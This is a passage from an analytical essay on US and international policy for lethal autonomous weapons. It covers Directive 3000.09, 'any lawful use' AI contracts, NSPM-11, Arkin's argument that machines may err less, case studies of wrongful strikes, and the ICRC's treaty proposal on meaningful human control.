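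Every other autonomous weapon needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They review the design and plans to verify that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon will break off or request input if it cannot keep within its limits, and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests.

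Before a weapon is fielded, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary as one of the three officials reviewing it. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Operators need suitable training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon must be able to detect changes in the surroundings or the data that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished their review.

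The Directive sets no maximum rate of wrongful strikes. In the glossary, the Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. The research under secretary oversees how minimum reliability thresholds are set. A weapon could therefore satisfy every item on the list and still make more mistakes than a human crew, if officials considered the number acceptable.

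Whether the swarm hunting the scattered tanks needs the two approvals depends largely on how the Pentagon intends to use it, so identical drones might be treated differently. If the Pentagon means the drones to search for tanks one at a time, the swarm needs both approvals. If the Pentagon fields it only for attacks on a formation that a commander has selected, it needs neither, but the regional commander has to make sure that nobody uses it to search for individual tanks without approval.

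Any of the four officials involved in the two reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not mention the separate duties to test weapons and check their legality, so, as written, it leaves them in place. Human Rights Watch (2023) still counts the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes. The U.S. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons, the expected duration and a description of the weapon. Because this notice comes after the waiver, it may discourage a bad decision but cannot prevent one.

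This process does not require a human in the loop. A person has to exercise judgment over how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but can do so before launch. The Directive also does not ban any class of weapon. Just Security offers a "natural reading" on which the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon. That can be true without a ban, because each weapon needs approval and none may have received it yet.

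There is little public evidence of how the review works in practice. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson told it in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The outlet inferred that either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. Lawfare later saw no evidence that this had changed. Congress now receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some of its members may know more. The Directive is carefully designed, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a dangerous weapon.

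### From "any lawful use" to NSPM-11

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the argument for government control into purchasing policy in January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three coordinated memoranda dated 9 January. The one on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) starts from Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Hegseth allowed 180 days for putting "any lawful use" into AI contracts, a period that ended in early July.

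A contract that permits any lawful use leaves the limits on use to the law. A supplier that signs one can object that a task is illegal, but not that its model is too unreliable for the task. The Pentagon's lawyers may disagree about what is legal, and on a classified network their interpretation will prevail in practice because the supplier cannot see the use in time to contest it. The Pentagon alone is then responsible for making sure the model is reliable enough. This is defensible if the Pentagon tests well, and it has access to classified data and battlefield conditions that a company lacks.

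The same strategy favours speed over procedure. It set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory, but it is unclear whether the board could use this power to skip a weapon's senior review, or whether Congress would hear about it if it did.

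Trump's memorandum turned the government's position in the dispute with suppliers into a presidential order. Its order to end contracts also covers companies that work only as subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers for purposes such as testing, sharing threat intelligence or urgent operations, but they must report each waiver to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

It is less clear that a clause like Anthropic's breaks the rules. The memorandum targets a company's "capability" to prevent the use of a system. A contractual ban that the supplier has no technical means of enforcing is hardly such a capability, although a court order enforcing the ban might be. Refusals trained into a model come closer, because they directly prevent some uses. Crowell & Moring's broader reading would still cover a clause like Anthropic's, and suppliers would be rash to rely on the narrower one.

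The memorandum also tells agencies to develop standard methods for testing AI and to train the people who use it. Horowitz sees more continuity than change between the memorandum and the Biden one it replaced. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the new memorandum's language on civil liberties as "lip service".

### The overdue update

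NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, and there was no public account of one. It may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it. The law requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, so Congress should know which happened.

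Outsiders therefore can't say what the update changed, if it exists. The instructions for it are vague. It has to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon must review it every year. Horowitz noted in June that officials had expected an update anyway, and thought that making the text clearer to the public could be useful in itself. Crowell & Moring thought the update might signal a major change in policy. Just Security hoped for a clearer definition of a "specific target group", which would help with the scattered tanks, and for guidance on AI agents that plan attacks instead of carrying them out.

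### Replies to the Pentagon's case

The first objection is that the executive branch can rewrite its own limits, as the uncertainty over the update illustrates. A deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 Directive, and another official could loosen it without a vote in Congress. A contract that permits whatever law and policy permit may then allow more than it did when it was signed, unless it is tied to the earlier text, as OpenAI says its own contract is.

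The offices that check the Pentagon's work are also short of resources. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for its operational testing office, which the Senate committee's draft would make responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises a Government Accountability Office audit that found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70% understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished. A blog's summary is weak evidence for the exact figures, but if they are roughly right, the Pentagon is asking suppliers to trust checks that it has not finished putting in place.

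Defenders can answer that Congress could make the rules permanent, and the Senate draft would do much of this. It would write the review process into law, specify criteria for testing, and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own Directive, and the Arms Control Association considered the Senate text's passage uncertain. Until such a law passes, the argument from democratic authority supports Congress better than the Pentagon. Nguyen concludes that lawmakers should have the power to set these limits.

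Critics also object that the word "lawful" restricts little where the law is unsettled. As of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. Humanitarian law protects a tank crew that is trying to surrender, but it does not specify how reliably a drone must recognise surrender before a commander may send it out alone, or how long an officer must look at a recommended target. On these points, "any lawful use" means any use the Pentagon's lawyers are prepared to defend. A treaty might eventually be more specific, but the United States does not support a ban. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes delegates in Geneva as sharply divided in March over binding language.

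Gaps in the law are a reason for legislators to act, but not obviously a reason for a company to fill them itself. Until legislators act, the company still has to decide whether to sell to the military, with no rule to defer to.

A final reply is that a buyer's freedom to choose its vendors does not oblige any vendor to sell. Elected leaders' authority over what soldiers do does not obviously extend to what a private company must build for them. Anthropic may reject the Pentagon's terms, just as the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's, without disrupting the chain of command. On paper, NSPM-11 leaves companies this choice, because it orders agencies to end contracts but does not compel companies to sign them. The Pentagon went further by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and courts have split over that step.

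The Pentagon has a stronger case when a supplier adds restrictions after the sale. By then, officers have trained on the product and built plans around it, so a new condition can do damage that an early refusal would not. This is a reason to settle the limits before the first deployment and to require long notice of any change. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would meet the first requirement, because it had been in the company's terms for the Pentagon from the start.

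## The case that machines may make fewer wrongful strikes than people

The judgment of trained soldiers may be a low standard, though Amodei doubted that fully autonomous weapons could meet it. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, though not perfectly. If he is right, some civilians will die because a company or a treaty keeps such machines off the battlefield. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls Arkin's case by far the most compelling argument that autonomy could bring moral gains, and criticizes most supporters of a ban for not acknowledging the possibility.

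### Arkin's argument

Frightened soldiers may shoot too early. Soldiers who have just lost a friend may want revenge, and people under stress tend to see what they expect to see. A robot feels no fear, anger or stress. A commander can also make it hold fire until the target is clear, even if that means losing it, because nobody on its own side dies when the enemy destroys it. Arkin expected robots to carry better sensors than soldiers and to combine reports from many sources faster than a person could. He also suggested that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and that its presence might deter some of those crimes.

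Several of these advantages do not require the machine to choose its own targets. A remotely piloted drone is as expendable as an autonomous one, because its pilot is somewhere safe. A person can monitor the output of better sensors, and a robot can report crimes without being armed. Autonomy itself lets the machine decide quickly, without emotion or expectation, and without relying on a radio link.

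Three years later, Arkin wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if robots did protect civilians better, there might be a moral requirement to use them. The US Army Research Office partly funded the paper. Arkin pointed out that Human Rights Watch had said much the same about precision-guided bombs in cities. He thought it contradictory for the organisation to demand a ban on autonomous weapons before research had shown whether they could protect civilians better.

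The argument needs four premises:

1. People make many wrongful strikes, and fear, anger, fatigue and false expectation cause a good share of them.
2. Engineers can build a weapon that lacks these weaknesses and has no others that are as bad.
3. Armed forces will use the weapon where it does better, set it to hold fire when in doubt, and not attack so much more often that the gain disappears.
4. Saving lives in this way outweighs any objection to a machine choosing whom to kill.

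The last of these claims is moral and the others are empirical, though the one about armed forces depends on how institutions behave rather than on engineering.

Arkin did not think anyone had yet built such a weapon, and he expected it to come "not soon and not easily". The unsolved problems he listed included telling fighters from civilians and recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. In a later article, he called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" but recommended autonomous weapons only for high-intensity wars between states and specialised missions, such as guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone.

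This puts him closer to Amodei than to people who want no restrictions. Keeping an unproven weapon out of use causes no extra civilian deaths until the weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. But a permanent ban might prevent anyone from finding out whether a weapon had reached that point, because few armies would pay to perfect one they could never use.

### The Army's survey in Iraq

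Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey in Iraq. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Army surgeon general's office organised the survey between August and October 2006 at the request of the commander there. About 10% of the soldiers and Marines reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* replied that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who reported mistreating civilians.

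The figures are disturbing, but they mostly describe how troops treated civilians face to face. A drone that hunts tanks would not replace a soldier searching a house, and the survey did not measure how often anyone attacked the wrong target.

Soldiers' conduct can also improve. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) studied a brigade in Iraq whose officers led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about clips from war films such as *Platoon*. They surveyed random samples of soldiers before and after the training. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The answers were self-reported, and the fighting may have changed between the two surveys. Still, if such brief training accounts for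 even half of the improvement, Arkin's human baseline partly reflected poor preparation.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), a sailor tracking the airliner left the device that reads identification signals fixed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter.

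Others in the control room then reported that the plane was descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it climbing, at about 12,000 feet. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Investigators thought stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they already believe, may have played a major role. They also said the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

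This strongly supports Arkin, who cites the case. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, in his review of the investigation, noted that Aegis could not identify aircraft types. Had the crew not mistaken the airliner for an F-14, it would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", heading for the ship and not answering warnings. The chairman doubted that the crew would then have acted differently.

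An autonomous system would have had the right altitude, but it would still have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft that come close, and the people writing that rule would have had the same fear of a surprise attack. Holding fire would also have carried a risk, because the system would have been protecting a ship full of sailors. The captain of a nearby American ship, USS Sides, recalled judging the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because of its course relative to his ship and the lack of radar signals from it.

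### Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Its intended target was a building a few hundred metres away that Afghan forces believed insurgents were using. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) describes a series of errors and equipment failures that preceded the strike. The crew had taken off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency, without a normal briefing or the list of protected sites. The aircraft's equipment then failed, so they could not send video or electronic messages. After what they took for a missile attack, they moved about eight miles away, and from there their targeting system matched the correct coordinates to an open field.

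The crew looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital, which roughly fitted the description they had. When the aircraft returned to its usual orbit, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew kept relying on the description. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but they did not notice the match. The investigators counted 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders, which ran the hospital, puts the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

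In this case a machine would very probably have done better. Software that followed the coordinates would have aimed first at a field and later at the intended building, and a computer can easily compare a position with a list of protected sites. But a cockpit alarm could have made that comparison and left the choice of target to the crew. The military's remedy was similar. It now loads the list into aircraft systems in advance, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). Such aids risk automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, if crews come to treat a silent alarm as permission to fire.

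### Kabul

An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the airport, and intelligence reports warned that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. U.S. Central Command (2021) said in a briefing that as many as six drones were watching a compound linked to the Islamic State when such a car arrived. The team followed the car, driven by an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for about eight hours. They saw men load it with what the team took for explosives, and fired when it stopped about three kilometres from the airport.

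General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of the command, stressed that this "was not a rushed strike". Later in the same briefing he said his forces had lacked the time to study the target properly. Both may be true, but the team evidently had more chances to confirm their suspicion than to question it during the eight hours they watched.

The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law. As an example of the bias, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that when Ahmadi's team received a computer bag, analysts linked it to the one the airport bomber had used. Video from two minutes before the strike contained evidence of a child at the compound. According to Vergun's *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in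 Kabul*, Said told reporters that the strike team "had the same data" as he did but only hours to judge it.

Software might have spotted the child. It seems less likely to have cleared Ahmadi, because the central mistake was to connect reports about a plot with this particular car. A program that looked for features of earlier attacks might well have flagged the bag, the car and the compound, just as the analysts did. The case also weakens the idea that safety from enemy fire leads to caution. The members of the strike cell were in Qatar and in no danger, but they believed that waiting could get other people killed. A robot guarding the airport would also have had to strike or wait, based on the level of certainty its commander had set.

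### Comparing people with machines

To test Arkin's claim, researchers would need to know how often people and machines attack the wrong target in the same conditions. Neither his 2010 paper nor his 2013 paper gives that rate for people or machines. He had tried his prototype only in simulation, and described the work as "baby-steps". Image recognition has improved enormously since then, and its routine use in Ukraine shows that soldiers find the software useful. It doesn't show that the software makes fewer wrongful strikes, because an army short of pilots may value a drone even if it sometimes hits the wrong target.

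Vincennes, Kunduz and Kabul do not provide a human error rate to compare with a machine's. They are famous because they went wrong, and calculating a rate would also require counting the strikes that went right and the mistakes that nobody discovered. In all three cases, American officers investigated American forces. Said repeatedly warned against extrapolating from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that his own account gives reasons to question how the whole drone programme works.

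Undiscovered mistakes could be common. American leaders defended the Kabul strike for more than two weeks before admitting the error, and by then The New York Times had done its own video investigation. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) reports that the full military report remained classified and that the newspaper had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages of a separate inquiry. If the strike had hit a remote road, perhaps nobody would have checked. Undiscovered mistakes affect machines too, because software trained on past strikes will learn from the ones the military wrongly recorded as successes.

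A fairer test would show the same footage to crews and to software, include cases as difficult as Kabul, and score both against what investigators later established. Even this test would cover only the conditions the testers thought of. Software recognises a tank by its resemblance to the tanks in its training images. Heavy snow, or a tractor with a steel cage welded on to protect it from drones, may cause it to give a wrong answer with a high confidence score. People make such mistakes too, but they can sometimes tell that something is odd and ask for help. They don't do this reliably, since the crews at Kunduz and Kabul had contrary evidence in front of them and did not act on it.

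An enemy will also try to cause errors. Someone who captures a drone can test disguises on it until one works, and the same disguise may fool every drone with the same software. A robot programmed to hold fire when a target is uncertain is especially easy to exploit. Fighters could start travelling in ambulances. The commander would then have to accept more losses or lower the level of certainty required before the robot fires, which would endanger patients in real ambulances. Whoever sets that level may be as frightened or angry as any soldier.

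Even at the same average error rate, identical machines can all make the same mistake at once, whereas human crews tend to make different mistakes at different times. If an update causes software to mistake water tankers for missile launchers, every drone that receives it may attack water tankers until somebody notices. Repairs can spread just as quickly, which is an advantage over retraining people. After the Kunduz strike, the American command had to give extra training to more than 9,000 people, whereas engineers could correct a whole fleet overnight, provided they had found the fault and did not introduce another.

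### Who answers for the mistake

Some objections would remain even if machines proved more accurate. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon nobody can, a problem known as the "responsibility gap". He reasoned that the programmers could not have predicted what the weapon would do, the commander did not control its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

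Arkin replies that robots are not moral agents, so a human must always bear responsibility for their use, whether a scientist, manufacturer, policymaker, commander or soldier. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, not who is responsible for its use. Their defence of autonomous weapons does not depend on adding up the lives saved, so it could appeal to people who distrust such calculations.

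The accountability gap also looks less unique to machines when compared with the human record. Investigators found no negligent or culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes, and the secretary of defense withdrew the only administrative censure. Lieutenant General Sami Said found no violation of law in the Kabul strike. After Kunduz, senior commanders reprimanded several people and removed an officer from command, but they did not treat the attack as a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. If accountability means that somebody goes to prison, having people in the targeting cycle has not reliably produced it.

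Sparrow can still point out that investigators could ask the Kunduz crew why they had ignored the coordinates, and then judge whether a reasonable crew would have done the same. Investigators can apply the same test to an autonomous weapon's strike if the fault lies in a decision someone made, such as giving a swarm an hour and a whole valley in which to look for tanks, but the test works badly if the fault came from an oddity in the training images that no competent engineer would have foreseen. A law could make the commander or the manufacturer liable anyway. That would compensate the victims' families and encourage testing, but it would not make the commander blameworthy for something nobody could have known.

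### Death by classification

Another objection is that killing someone because a machine classified them as a target violates human dignity. On this view, the killing is wrong because no person considered whether this particular human being should die, and it is wrong even if the victim was an enemy soldier whom the army could legally kill.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* replies with a basic standard for respecting dignity in a just war. An attack must be necessary, distinguish fighters from civilians, not target civilians, and keep incidental harm to them as low as possible. A machine meets the standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would. This is a sensible test of conduct, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the attacker's reasons matter as well as the result. A better reply is that war already kills many people whom nobody has considered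 individually, as when a gunner shells a treeline and may never know who was under it.

Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have usually admitted, at least in some settings, and that the theory behind calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have maintained. He still finds that theory strong enough to support a prohibition, because people owe their enemies a certain respect even in war, and a machine cannot show it.

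How much weight this objection deserves against a lower death toll is a moral judgment. A civilian living near the front might reasonably prefer the weapon that is less likely to kill her, even if it is incapable of respect. The objection hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles or a munition that destroys an unstaffed radar. Its application to the scattered tanks is less clear, because the software would be classifying vehicles but the strike would kill the crews inside.

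## The case for a binding rule on meaningful human control

A supplier's refusal covers only its own software, and Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty whose limits would apply whether a drone's software came from Anthropic, a Chinese start-up or the army's own programmers. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups it helped to found, also want a treaty. A week before a treaty conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, but they could not avoid its limits by changing suppliers.

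The ICRC wants to prohibit the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable and regulate the rest. Both proposals follow from the principle that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force.

### Where the term comes from

Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in a paper on British policy. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control but had not explained what that meant. Article 36 asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, and that November it sent CCW delegates a memorandum setting out the requirements. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the area, the weapon's likely effects and why a particular object has come up as a target, so an officer who just presses a button whenever a light comes on would not have meaningful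 control. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version in 2015 that is closer to ordinary military practice. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. It also requires that engineers have designed and tested the weapon for effective control and that operators have proper training, so control depends partly on work that other people did years before the attack.

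In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known philosophical analysis of meaningful human control, adapting a theory of moral responsibility to machines. Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants a tank destroyed because it threatens his brigade. If the crew climb out with their hands up, his reason no longer applies, and a weapon that fires anyway fails the condition. Their "tracing" condition requires that, for anything the weapon does, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible.

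Neither condition requires anyone to be watching the weapon. A munition out of radio contact could meet both, while an officer who personally approves strikes could fail the tracing condition if he doesn't understand the system recommending them. Under the tracing condition, nobody controls a weapon if nobody could answer for what it does, so Sparrow's responsibility gap becomes a reason for restraint. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) also links control to accountability. The tracking condition is less convenient for campaigners, because it would count in favour of a machine that noticed surrenders more reliably than soldiers do.

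Other accounts require more from the person in charge during the attack. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) expect that person to follow the system's behaviour as it happens, understand it well enough to intervene if it fails, and take responsibility for the result. Taken literally, this would rule out any munition that flies in radio silence. Article 36 (2025) now also emphasises things that an outsider could check, including limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. The ICRC bases its proposal largely on such limits.

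### The ICRC's proposal

Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible treaty under the CCW. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots (2026) considered the text good enough to start negotiating from, but the ICRC asked for additions in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026).

The draft already prohibited weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC would also prohibit any autonomous weapon designed or used so that people set it off by their "presence, proximity or contact". That wording follows the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. The ICRC would also prohibit any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents people. A target profile is the general description, such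 as a shape or heat signature, that a weapon compares with its sensor readings.

The main legal reason for this prohibition is that a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look similar to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Its objection is moral as well. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The ICRC and the UN secretary-general had already called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that we must not cross" in a 2023 appeal, quoted in *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

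The other addition would restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Many other objects are lawful targets only for a time. For example, an army may use a civilian bus to carry troops and return it an hour later, and a munition still searching for that bus could then strike it with families on board.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out further limits. States would have to limit a weapon's operating time, area and number of strikes, and could use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A person would have to supervise it and be able to intervene and switch it off in time. A weapon that did not allow this would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' December draft, contained several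 similar limits and would also have stopped a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

The ICRC presents much of the proposal as existing practice. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, and almost always with a supervisor. The proposal would therefore change little about how they use these weapons today, but it would constrain the swarms and loitering munitions that many of them are developing.

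The ICRC's approach also leaves a large gap because it deals with decision-support systems separately. An officer who approves hundreds of software-generated targets in a city each day would not break these rules, regardless of how much protection that approval gives.

### A radar at sea and a gunman in a town

A munition that spends two hours searching a stretch of open sea for the radars of enemy warships is an autonomous weapon system. So is a drone that searches a town for armed people, because in both cases nobody selects the particular ship or person.

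| Condition | Munition searching for warship radars | Drone searching for armed people |
|---|---|---|
| Users can predict the effects | Yes, if tests show that it ignores civilian radars | Doubtful, because many kinds of people carry guns |
| People do not trigger it | Met | Not met, so prohibited |
| Targets are military by nature | Met | Not met |
| Limited duration | Met, if two hours is short enough for the traffic | Could be met |
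| Limited area | Met, if it cannot leave a fixed zone | Could be met |
| Limited number of strikes | Met, with one warhead | Met by one drone, harder for a swarm |
| No civilians present | Met only away from shipping and fishing | Not met |
| Supervision, or self-destruction | Met with a working link or a reliable timer | Could be met |

The munition complies only if the commander plans carefully. Merchant ships and fishing boats carry radars too, so the software has to tell their signals from a warship's. At 55 kilometres an hour, a warship can travel 110 kilometres in two hours and may end up among ferries outside a port. The commander therefore has to choose a zone that will still be free of civilian traffic when the time runs out. The ban on targeting people does not apply, even though there are sailors aboard, because the weapon responds to the ship's radar.

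Shortening the drone's flight or reducing the area it covers would not bring it under meaningful human control. The commander wants to attack people who are fighting for the enemy, but the software responds to people who appear to be holding guns, who may include police officers or shopkeepers guarding their stock. In the philosophers' terms, the drone fails to track the commander's reason. If an operator instead picked out one gunman on the video and the drone only followed him, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and the ICRC's proposal would not cover it, even if the operator had picked the wrong man.

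The scattered tanks fall between these cases. A tank is military by nature, but the swarm would have to search a large area. The swarm might comply in an empty desert, but in farmland with villages it would fail the condition that no civilians be present, even if it never mistook a tractor for a tank.

Arkin's argument is strongest in the case of the town. If a drone could some day recognise civilians and surrendering fighters better than frightened soldiers clearing the same street, the ban would still forbid it. The ICRC says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violations. This is partly a prediction about technology and could prove wrong, but the proposed ban applies "in all circumstances". That will not bother anyone who accepts the moral objection, but others might prefer a ban that states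 have to review after a fixed period.

### The difference from "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's standard applies to a person's decision to use force, which can be made entirely before launch. Meaningful human control also requires that the person be able to foresee, within narrow bounds, what the weapon will do after launch or, on stricter accounts, be able to stop it.

The difference matters most for the drone in the town. Directive 3000.09 bans no class of target, so senior officials could approve the drone, while the ICRC's treaty would prevent officials in any member state from doing so. The radar munition might be acceptable under both standards.

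Defenders of the American wording can point out that control does not guarantee good judgment, since the crew at Kunduz fully controlled their gun. Campaigners can reply that "appropriate" lets each armed force decide how much human involvement it needs. The negotiating text that Article 36 discussed combined the two standards as "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which is easier to agree on because each side can stress the word it prefers.

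### Vagueness

Critics object that "meaningful" has no agreed definition, so a state could sign a treaty and carry on as before. This is a fair criticism of the phrase by itself. Humanitarian law already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", but armies have had decades to work out what those words require through manuals and training.

This criticism is weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would work without the phrase "meaningful human control". In a submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC said that human control should guide the drafting and interpretation of a treaty even if the text does not list it as a requirement. An inspector with access to the software can check whether a weapon's target profile represents people, without deciding what counts as meaningful control.

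The limits on time, area and scale are vague because the ICRC gives no figures. Treaties can be more exact. For example, a weapon that releases explosive submunitions escapes the ban on cluster munitions only if it contains fewer than ten of them and meets other conditions. Negotiators could likewise limit how long a weapon may search for a target, though a two-hour search that may be harmless in mid-ocean could be reckless near a harbour. A workable text would probably need fixed limits for some settings and a general duty for the others.

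### Whether existing law is enough

Humanitarian law already prohibits attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, whatever the technology. Opponents of a treaty conclude that states should apply existing law. The ICRC accepts much of this argument. It derives most of the limits it proposes from existing rules, and says that a rigorous legal review of new weapons should already impose many of them.

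The ICRC replies that states disagree about what those rules require of autonomous weapons. One government's lawyers may approve a drone that another's would reject, and nothing requires them to agree. A specific prohibition would settle the question for every member, and engineers would know what not to build before they had spent years on it.

The history of landmines supports this reply. The duty to distinguish civilians from fighters already applied to mines, but states added restrictions in 1980, tightened them in 1996, and in 1997 most of them banned anti-personnel mines outright. The ICRC says the number of mine victims has fallen greatly since then. It also acknowledges that some military powers will not give up the weapon before their potential adversaries do.

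The ICRC's preferred precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before anyone had used the weapons in battle. The precedent is encouraging, but armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas a drone that finds enemy infantry despite jamming would be very useful. The landmine ban may therefore be a better guide to how military powers would respond to a binding rule.

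### Control at launch

The strongest objection is that human control is necessary but can be exercised entirely before launch. A gunner cannot recall a shell, yet nobody says the shell is out of human control. If a commander understands a munition, chooses the area and time, and reasonably expects every strike to be lawful, it is not obvious what a supervisor would add.

The ICRC agrees with much of this. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because no one has to make a decision after that. At that point, the commander must be satisfied that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, throughout the area and period in which the weapon operates. The limits on targets, time and area exist to make this judgment possible. A judgment at launch might well be enough for the radar munition, provided that the munition disabled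 itself on time.

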